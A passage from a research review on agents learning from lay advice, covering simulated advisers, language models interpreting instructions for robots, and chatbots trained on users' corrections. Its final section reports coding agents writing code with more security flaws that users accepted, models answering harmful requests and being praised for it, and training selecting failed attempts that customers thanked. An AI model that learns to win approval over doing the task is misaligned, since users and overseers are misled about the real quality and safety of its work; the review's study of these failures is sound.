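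The coach can also watch a recording and add advice afterwards, which could suit lay people, who often respond too late to a moving agent. The system then works out which actions the advice called for and trains the agent on those. In simulation, this worked at least as well as live advice in the mazes but less well in BabyAI.

### What a simulated adviser can vary

A simulated adviser lets researchers change one human trait while everything else stays the same. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists seven such traits: accuracy, availability, delay, extent of knowledge, preconceptions about the task, a preference for praise or criticism, and shifting goals.

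The same work demonstrates the approach on Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, with 36 simulated users whose accuracy and availability each varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Each user trained 100 agents for 100 episodes each, or 360,000 episodes in total, which would be impractical with people. The simulated user judged the agent's last action, and the agent received an extra reward of +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval.

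A short calculation helps to explain the results. If the user judges a share v of actions and is right with probability p, a correct action earns an average extra reward of

v × [ p − (1 − p) ] = v(2p − 1)

When a user judges every action, the agent receives an average reward of 0.6 per correct action if the user is 80% accurate, 0.2 at 60% and −0.2 at 40%. Below 50%, the judgements favour wrong actions on average, and performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%. A perfectly accurate user who judges only a fifth of the actions provides the same average of 0.2 as a 60% accurate user who judges them all. In the simulation, a little accurate advice helped greatly, and additional advice helped progressively less.

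### Where simulated and real advisers differ

The students from the previous section who judged actions worked on the same task, with almost the same rewards. They were right little more than half the time, which puts them between the simulated users with 40% and 60% accuracy, where the effect changes from harmful to helpful. A designer who assumed 80% accuracy would have expected far too much from them. The simulated users also made mistakes at random, unlike a person who has misunderstood part of the task or presses a key too late.

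Simulated advice can rank methods in the wrong order, which matters even to researchers who don't need it to predict exact scores. For example, a researcher who gives simulated judges and simulated recommenders the same accuracy leaves out what may be the most important difference between them, since the students who recommended actions were far more accurate than those who acted as judges.

Simulations can also be too pessimistic. When Watkins and colleagues replaced some of their coach's waypoints with wrong ones, heavy errors significantly reduced the agent's success. But the coach kept giving each wrong waypoint until the agent reached the next one, while a person would probably notice the problem and correct it.

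Some simulations leave out the hardest part of the person's job. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the simulated user starts with a complete set of rules and gives them to the agent one at a time. A real person would have to think of the rules first, and none of the five Mario players mentioned chasms without a prompt. A simulated adviser also needs a solution before the experiment starts. Harrison and colleagues had to train 1,000 agents to serve as "teachers", and Watkins and colleagues needed a program that could find the shortest route.

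Researchers can add delays, boredom or changes of mind to a simulation, but they need data from people to know how much to add. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* calls for more experiments comparing simulated advisers with human ones. Such experiments could follow the example of research on spoken dialogue systems. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon trained a program in simulation to conduct dialogues, then tested it with real users to see how well the results transferred.

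Researchers can also simulate people with language models. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of simulated users in the evaluation of interactive systems, emphasises the same advantages of control and repeatability. A language model can phrase advice in many more ways than a grammar can. But its advice may also be better informed and more thorough than most players' advice, so an agent that learns well from it might still struggle with a person who forgets to mention the chasms.

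## Trials in which a language model interprets the lay person's words

A language model can also interpret a real person's words for the agent. Earlier systems relied on hand-written word lists, grammars or a few hundred translated examples. The sentiment filter for Mario could separate advice from warnings but could not work out that a "pit" was a chasm. Because a pretrained language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, it can handle most ordinary wording and use general knowledge, such as the fact that coffee damages laptops.

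The language model's own knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. If a robot improves after a person gives advice, the model might have produced the same improvement without that advice. A fair test compares the results of using the model with the person's advice against the results of using the model alone.

Most of the trials below involve robots. These robots imitate demonstrations, infer a reward from demonstrations and then plan, or run programs that a language model writes. None of them learn by trial and error from a reward.

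### Turning a description into features

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, had the language model GPT-4 choose a robot's features. Their method, Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA), starts from a description such as "Bring me a fruit" and works as follows:

1. A vision program turns the camera image into a list of objects and their properties, such as color.
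2. GPT-4 receives the description and answers yes or no to whether each type of object and each color or texture matters for the task. The simulated version had 29 types of object and 81 colors and textures, which makes 110 questions.
3. An image editor replaces the pixels of the relevant objects with ones and everything else with zeros.
4. A neural network learns from demonstrations which action to take, using only this simplified image.

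GPT-4 turns the description into an image, and the network receives that image instead of the description. A network that has learned to pick up tomatoes and apples can also respond to "Bring me a fruit", because GPT-4 turns the new request into the same kind of image.

Peng and colleagues compared the features GPT-4 chose as relevant to a task with those chosen by 18 people from the MIT community. The 13 tasks for a simulated robot arm included picking up "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan. In one condition, people typed in the relevant features themselves while looking at the full list, and in the other, they edited GPT-4's answers. The robot succeeded about as often with GPT-4's unedited answers as with the edited ones or with people's own lists, and using GPT-4 saved people a significant amount of time. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, the robot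 did better with any of the three kinds of list than with imitation without feature selection.

The tasks favoured the model, however. The researchers wrote the descriptions, and three of them decided which objects were correct. Everyone agrees on which letters are vowels and which objects hold water, so participants had no private knowledge to add. Participants also never described a task in their own words.

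Nor does the result show that these features would suit Q-learning, which may need more features than a network that only copies actions.

### Preferences that the description leaves out

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, tested LGA on preferences that people hadn't mentioned. They looked for pairs of demonstrations in which a person acted differently although the description and the selected features were the same. For example, a person throwing away a can might walk straight across a shirt on the floor but go around a drill. The system asks GPT-4 what preferences, such as avoiding electronics, could explain the difference and how probable each explanation is.

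The system then uses entropy to decide whether to ask the person. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the explanations:

H = −Σ p log p

If GPT-4 gives one explanation a probability of 80% and two others 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 (with logarithms to base 2). The researchers set the threshold at 1, so the system accepts the first explanation. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 and the system asks the person.

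For preferences that most people share, such as picking ripe tomatoes or avoiding a hot stove, the system worked without asking anyone. It tended to do better than LGA and plain imitation, but the advantage was significant in only four of nine tasks.

Twelve people aged 18 to 29 then stated more personal preferences, such as a favourite food or a dish to serve it on. They found writing a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than picking features from a list. The robot also succeeded more often when it used their answers than when it used GPT-4's best guess. The researchers reported a significant difference in success only between using people's answers and using ordinary LGA, which ignores unstated preferences. They called ordinary LGA the strongest competitor, so guessing people's personal preferences seems to have been no better than ignoring them.

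The correct answers in this test were the features that each participant had selected from the list. The result therefore shows that a sentence can largely replace a checklist. It also shows that the person's input helps when the task depends on information that only they have, though the researchers chose the tasks with this in mind.

### Features for a reward function

Features can also help a robot work out from a demonstration what a person wants. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because the robot infers the reward from behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a reward. One demonstration usually fits many rewards. If a person guides a robot arm around a laptop, they may want to protect the laptop, keep the arm close to themselves or have it move in a curve.

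Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" to narrow down the possibilities. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any change in the predicted reward:

| r(state with noise) − r(state) |

For example, if moving the table changes the predicted reward from 2 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.6. Since the method doesn't delete the number, the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake by the language model.

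If the person only says "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm detoured around the table, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the table". Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data. But in the simulations, they generated both the preferences and the robot's movements. The preferences covered every combination of five features that could each be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, except the one in which all five were irrelevant (3^5 − 1 = 242). The simulations therefore test the algorithm thoroughly but provide weak evidence about how lay people word their instructions.

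*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets people correct the features of a robot's reward over several rounds. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden this to all electronic devices, and remove irrelevant features such as the distance to a bowl. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot infers the weights from demonstrations. This inference assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's total reward.

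A small example shows why a missing feature matters. Suppose there are only two paths. One has five steps near electronics and the other has none. If each such step has a weight of −0.5, the rewards are −2.5 and 0, so the person should take the safer path with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−2.5) = 0.92

With a weight of zero, the probability would be 0.5, so seeing the person take the safer path is evidence for the negative weight. But if the robot has no feature for electronics and the paths are otherwise alike, both have the same reward whatever the weights are, and the robot can't learn anything from the demonstration.

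In the user study, 12 people from a university pool, five of them with little or no experience of robots, typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly higher for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than a method that could only add features. They rated it significantly higher than a method that could only remove features only for understanding their intent. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of the five corrections.

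However, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, and showed them the correct movement next to the robot's current one. A language model could probably guess from the task that coffee should be kept away from electronics and candles away from paper. The study didn't test how well the model guessed without a correction, so it can't show how much the participants added. The researchers also acknowledge that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. The step that broadens a feature could cause such a failure, for instance if someone wants to protect one particular laptop but doesn't mind coffee near an old calculator.

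### Correcting a robot while it works

People can also tell a robot what to do next. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one neural network chooses an instruction such as "pick up the bag" about every four seconds, and another carries it out. Both networks learn by imitation, and the instructions play much the same role as options. A person can say "stop" and then give a correction such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaces the first network's choice. The system saves each correction with the camera images, and the researchers later retrain the first network to give similar instructions by itself.

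Operators without a background in computer science or robotics research corrected a two-armed robot in three tasks: packing objects into a bag, preparing trail mix and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. Live corrections raised the success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how much of it the robot had to complete. After retraining, the robot's success rate without live help was 15 to 45 points higher than before. Each condition had 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is three more successes.

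These operators may have been better advisers than a newcomer would be, because they also collected the demonstrations from which the robot learned, describing each skill aloud before performing it. Although they had no technical training, they knew what the robot could do and which words it had learned. A newcomer might ask for a movement that the robot had not learned.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, choose the instructions without a person. It performed poorly even with a carefully written prompt. For example, it told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. This suggests general knowledge was not enough, but GPT-4V had no training on the robot's data, whereas the operators had practice with the robot. Models of this kind have also improved since 2024.

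In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to choose the instructions. This let people make more complicated requests, such as for a vegetarian sandwich for someone who is allergic to pickles, and corrections such as "that's not trash". The researchers showed another model images of the robot with labels such as "pick up KitKat" and had it invent something a user might have said beforehand, such as "Can you get me something sweet?", so they did not have to collect all of the requests from people. The robot again learned by imitation.

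Across three tasks, the trained model's instructions were over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's in matching the user's request and the situation. One of GPT-4o's instructions to the robot was "pick up bermuda triangle". When an expert typed the instructions instead, the robot carried them out almost perfectly.

Every condition included a request, so this comparison tests which interpreter handles the request best but not whether the request was needed. In these tasks it clearly was, because no model can infer an allergy from a picture of a sandwich.

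### Corrections from a person or from a model

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) directly compared human corrections with a model's. In their system, ARCHITECT, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for a robot arm from a spoken or written instruction. If the robot fails, a person might say "grasp the cup from the top", and the language model revises the program and stores the lesson in a library for later tasks. The system learns the new task without reinforcement learning or imitation, although some of its tools, such as its object recogniser, rely on pretrained models.

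The researchers tested the final programs ten times on each of eight tasks. In one condition, a human expert gave corrections in up to five rounds per task. In the other, a vision-language model gave them.

| Task | Success with model's corrections | Success with expert's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Put banana on plate | 80% | 80% |
| Put block in basket | 70% | 70% |
| Put baseball in bucket | 40% | 100% |
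| Put apple and bread in bowl | 0% | 80% |
| Take bread out of cluttered box | 0% | 70% |
| Close drawer | 40% | 90% |
| Fold cloth into triangle | 70% | 80% |
| Uncover banana and put it on plate | 0% | 80% |

On average, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts with the expert's corrections and 37.5% with the model's. Some of the figures are inconsistent. In the cloth task, for example, the robot reportedly succeeded in 70% of attempts with the model's corrections but met only 62% of the goal conditions on average, which is impossible if success means meeting all of them. But an error of this size wouldn't explain the overall difference.

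The expert made no difference in the two easiest tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the expert's advantage in the other tasks to physical problems that are hard to detect in camera images. For example, a depth sensor may misjudge the height of a surface, so the gripper releases an object too early. Many lay people standing nearby could probably see the gap, but an expert may be better at describing it in a way that helps the language model fix the program.

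In a separate study, six other people corrected the robot without using robotics jargon. They first helped it place a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to place a box upright on a shelf. Without the lessons from the first task or any new corrections, it failed for all six participants. With the lessons, it succeeded for four of them: all three who had given more than one correction and one of the three who had given only one.

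The corrections still helped after people had stopped giving them, which is encouraging, but six participants is a very small sample. Four saw an improvement and two saw no change, which gives p = 0.125 in a two-sided sign test. In another comparison, the lessons reduced the corrections the robot needed from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial (p = 0.036).

### Whether the model still needs the person

The best argument against lay advice is that a language model already has most of the knowledge people would give. When choosing features, people had to think about each item on a list and could forget some, while using GPT-4 took less of their time and produced an equally useful list. A model could also give a Mario agent advice about chasms, which all five players left out of their free explanations. Feedback can even make a strong model's output worse. In chatbot experiments, *User Feedback Provides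 a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a large model wrote better replacement answers without users' feedback.

People know things about their own situation that aren't in any model's training data. These include physical facts, such as a gripper that stops too high above the table, and personal ones, such as an allergy or a favourite food. Better sensors and models could gradually make advice about physical facts unnecessary, but people will still need to supply the personal facts unless they have already revealed them in some other way.

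Detecting when a system lacks this information is harder. An entropy threshold works only if the model's uncertainty is high when its guess is likely to be wrong. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a 90% probability to a person having walked around a drill because they avoid electronics, when they actually avoid sharp tools. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, too low to trigger a question, so the system will protect laptops and may ignore knives. The robot has the most to learn from people with unusual preferences, but the model is also most likely to assign a high probability to a wrong guess about them.

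Reinforcement learning would catch some mistakes of this kind, because an agent that learns from a game's score can abandon advice that a language model has misunderstood. In a 2025 study by Colas, Mills and colleagues, game agents received players' free-form advice through a language model. Hwang and colleagues also describe systems in which a language model turns an instruction into a reward for reinforcement learning. If the model misinterprets the instruction, the agent learns to pursue the wrong goal and gets better at it with practice. The person then has to notice the mistake in the robot's behaviour, because the reward won't show it.

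## Evidence from ordinary users who correct language models

When a user tells a chatbot "shorter", or tells a coding assistant "that is the wrong file", the language model is the learner rather than an interpreter of advice for a robot or a game agent. These users want a better answer, and nobody has asked them to teach.

A language model fits the description of a reinforcement learner fairly well. Its state is the conversation so far, its actions are tokens (words or parts of words), and its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. A user's correction becomes part of the state, so it usually changes the next answer without any training. But the model may well repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless training has changed the policy.

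### One correction, three training signals

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." A training method can use this complaint in at least three ways.

**Rewriting the answer.** In the method of Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a language model revises the earlier answer in light of the complaint, here to "YES". Training then teaches the model to prefer the rewrite to the original when it sees the question alone. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training and tries to maximise

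log σ( β [ log(p⁺ / q⁺) − log(p⁻ / q⁻) ] )

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the rewrite and the original, q⁺ and q⁻ are the frozen copy's, β sets how sharply the method separates the two answers, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of "YES" and halves that of the longer answer, then with β = 1 the bracket is log 4 and σ rises to 0.8.

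**Inferring a reward.** A program can instead turn the complaint into a score, such as −1, and make the whole answer less likely. Like any critique, this score doesn't distinguish the "YES", which was fine, from the rest, which was not. Jin and colleagues infer a more informative reward. A language model summarises what the user has wanted in past conversations, perhaps "no extra words". A reward model then uses this summary to score 64 new answers to the question, and the best and worst become the preferred and rejected answers in the formula above. This also works for questions the user never followed up.

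**Learning from hindsight.** Kleine Buening and colleagues don't generate a new answer. They show the model the question together with the later complaint and calculate how probable each token of its original answer would have been. The training signal for a token is

A = log [ p(token with the complaint) / p(token without it) ]

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The signals are 0.05 and −3.0, so training barely changes how likely the model is to write "YES" but strongly discourages it from continuing. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing. The idea comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies it to feedback from the environment.

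### How often users offer corrections

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of logged conversations.

| Set | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations | Over 1 million conversations |
| WildFeedback | WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback | About 20,000 conversations |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | About 1 million conversations |
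| SWE-chat | Developers who agreed to share their sessions with coding agents | Almost 18,000 sessions |

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the users' messages in WildChat. About 27% were first requests, 40% were new requests, 27% were further attempts that included feedback, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% were praise. Feedback that a model could act on therefore made up about 36% of the messages after the first. Beyond the fifth turn, feedback rose to 83% of users' messages, perhaps because people with a satisfactory answer had already left.

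Hand-labelled conversations suggest a much higher rate. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat users and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. But it counted simple rephrasing and requests for more information as feedback, and the labelled conversations averaged about six user messages, compared with 2.5 turns in WildChat as a whole.

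Automatic counts are also unreliable. With Liu and colleagues' best prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it labelled as feedback were something else. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but the WildChat figures still depend on its labels alone. The same caution applies to the more than 170,000 samples of feedback that *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted automatically.

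Many genuine corrections shouldn't apply to every user who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the model shouldn't give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a language model classified only 47.9% of natural feedback as something that should apply to all users with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 classifications.

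Corrections are at least as common in programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to the coding agent Claude Code, again according to a model's labels. Even so, 87.5% of all sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, so correcting the agent seems to be a normal part of getting work done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses a larger set of 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent.

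The developers in SWE-chat are not lay people in the ordinary sense, and the most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker" with a stable goal. WildChat contains less information about its users. When Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 of them, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers suitable for beginners. These preferences do not show whether the users know the subject or have studied machine learning.

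### Training on old conversations

Liu and colleagues took conversations in which GPT-4o-mini had detected a complaint and asked the same model to write new answers. It saw the complaint in one condition and only the user's request in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these answers per condition. The table shows the results for complaints from WildChat; higher scores are better.

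| Model and test | Before training | New answers without complaint | New answers with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Vicuna even scored lower on WildBench than before training. Treating reactions as simple scores also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data.

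Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. The personal corrections probably make this worse. A model that learns from "shorter" is shown only the original request during training, so it may learn to give everyone short answers. GPT-4o-mini's labelling errors are another likely cause, since some of the messages it labelled as complaints probably weren't.

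Jin and colleagues reduced both problems by giving the model a summary of each user's preferences and discarding poor rewrites. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and had another model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from WildChat users. The judge preferred Llama's answers 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used it. Feedback added nearly six points on the WildChat conversations but only half a point on AlpacaEval, a standard test with no user history, where the score rose from 20.9 to 34.7 without feedback and to 35.2 with it.

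The filtering mattered more than this difference. Training on the corrections raised scores by 23 points on the test with real users' requests and 18 on standard tests when a reward model had removed the poor examples, but by only about 3 points without this filtering. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the reward model selects examples. A variety of users also helped, as conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people.

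In another test, Jin and colleagues reported that feedback from simulated users raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had already marked, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users would find those errors.

Training from hindsight brought smaller but fairly consistent gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on that test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding questions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of selected ones, it gained less and got slightly worse at maths and coding.

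In these experiments, the users had corrected a different model from the one being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so some complaints might refer to errors that the new answers don't contain. A model might learn more from corrections of its own mistakes, but these logs can't be used to test this.

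### Whether a model judge can see the improvement

Language models scored most of these results and may undervalue corrections. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examined 1,000 real cases in which users complained. A large model addressed the complaint in 89% of its revised answers when given the feedback and in 70% without it. A small model did so in 53% and 26%.

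The researchers then selected the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had dealt with the complaint. A strong model used as a judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seemed to favour changes in style over corrections of content. The previous section's finding that a large model wrote better replacement answers without feedback came from this same judge, so it is weak evidence that feedback makes answers worse.

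The evidence against the judge has weaknesses too. Another model decided whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and on the real cases its decisions agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An answer written with the complaint in view is also more likely to address it, even if the user was wrong. The result is more convincing for errors that the researchers planted, where kappa was 0.81 and feedback raised the large model's success from 86.3% to 95.6%. These tests covered only revised answers, so they don't settle whether a model trained on corrections will do better in later conversations.

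### What approval can hide

A satisfied user may still have received a bad answer. In SWE-chat sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, a scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The developers had accepted this code into their projects. A system that treated accepted code as a success would learn to repeat flaws its users had missed.

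Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for answering harmful requests it should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone can't distinguish such users from well-meaning ones.

### Learning while in use

The gains above came from training on fixed sets of old conversations, not from a live product, where the model would change its users' next messages as it learned. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents continuously on users' replies, including corrections and repeated requests. Measuring what the corrections add would require a comparison group of users whose agent did not learn from corrections. Jin and colleagues predict that a continually updated model would improve much more than theirs did.

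In one experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted to a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. The simulated user always reacted according to a fixed preference, so it was probably easier to learn from than most real users.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, made the simulated users less helpful. A small language model shopped for them by day and trained each night on the attempts they seemed to approve of. A second model, which did not learn during the experiment, judged from their reactions whether they approved. On the first night in three of five runs, this second model mistook one to three polite farewells for approval, such as a customer thanking the shopping model for trying, although the shopping model had bought nothing.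 The shopping model's score in these runs fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered. When its training attempts were selected by their true outcomes instead, its average score after two weeks was 62.

Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons. Real users might provide even fewer, since praise made up only about 1% of messages in WildChat. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, so the experiment can't measure how often real customers thank a system that has failed them.

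A stricter reader can't help if users don't know the outcome. In a simulated customer-service task, customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.
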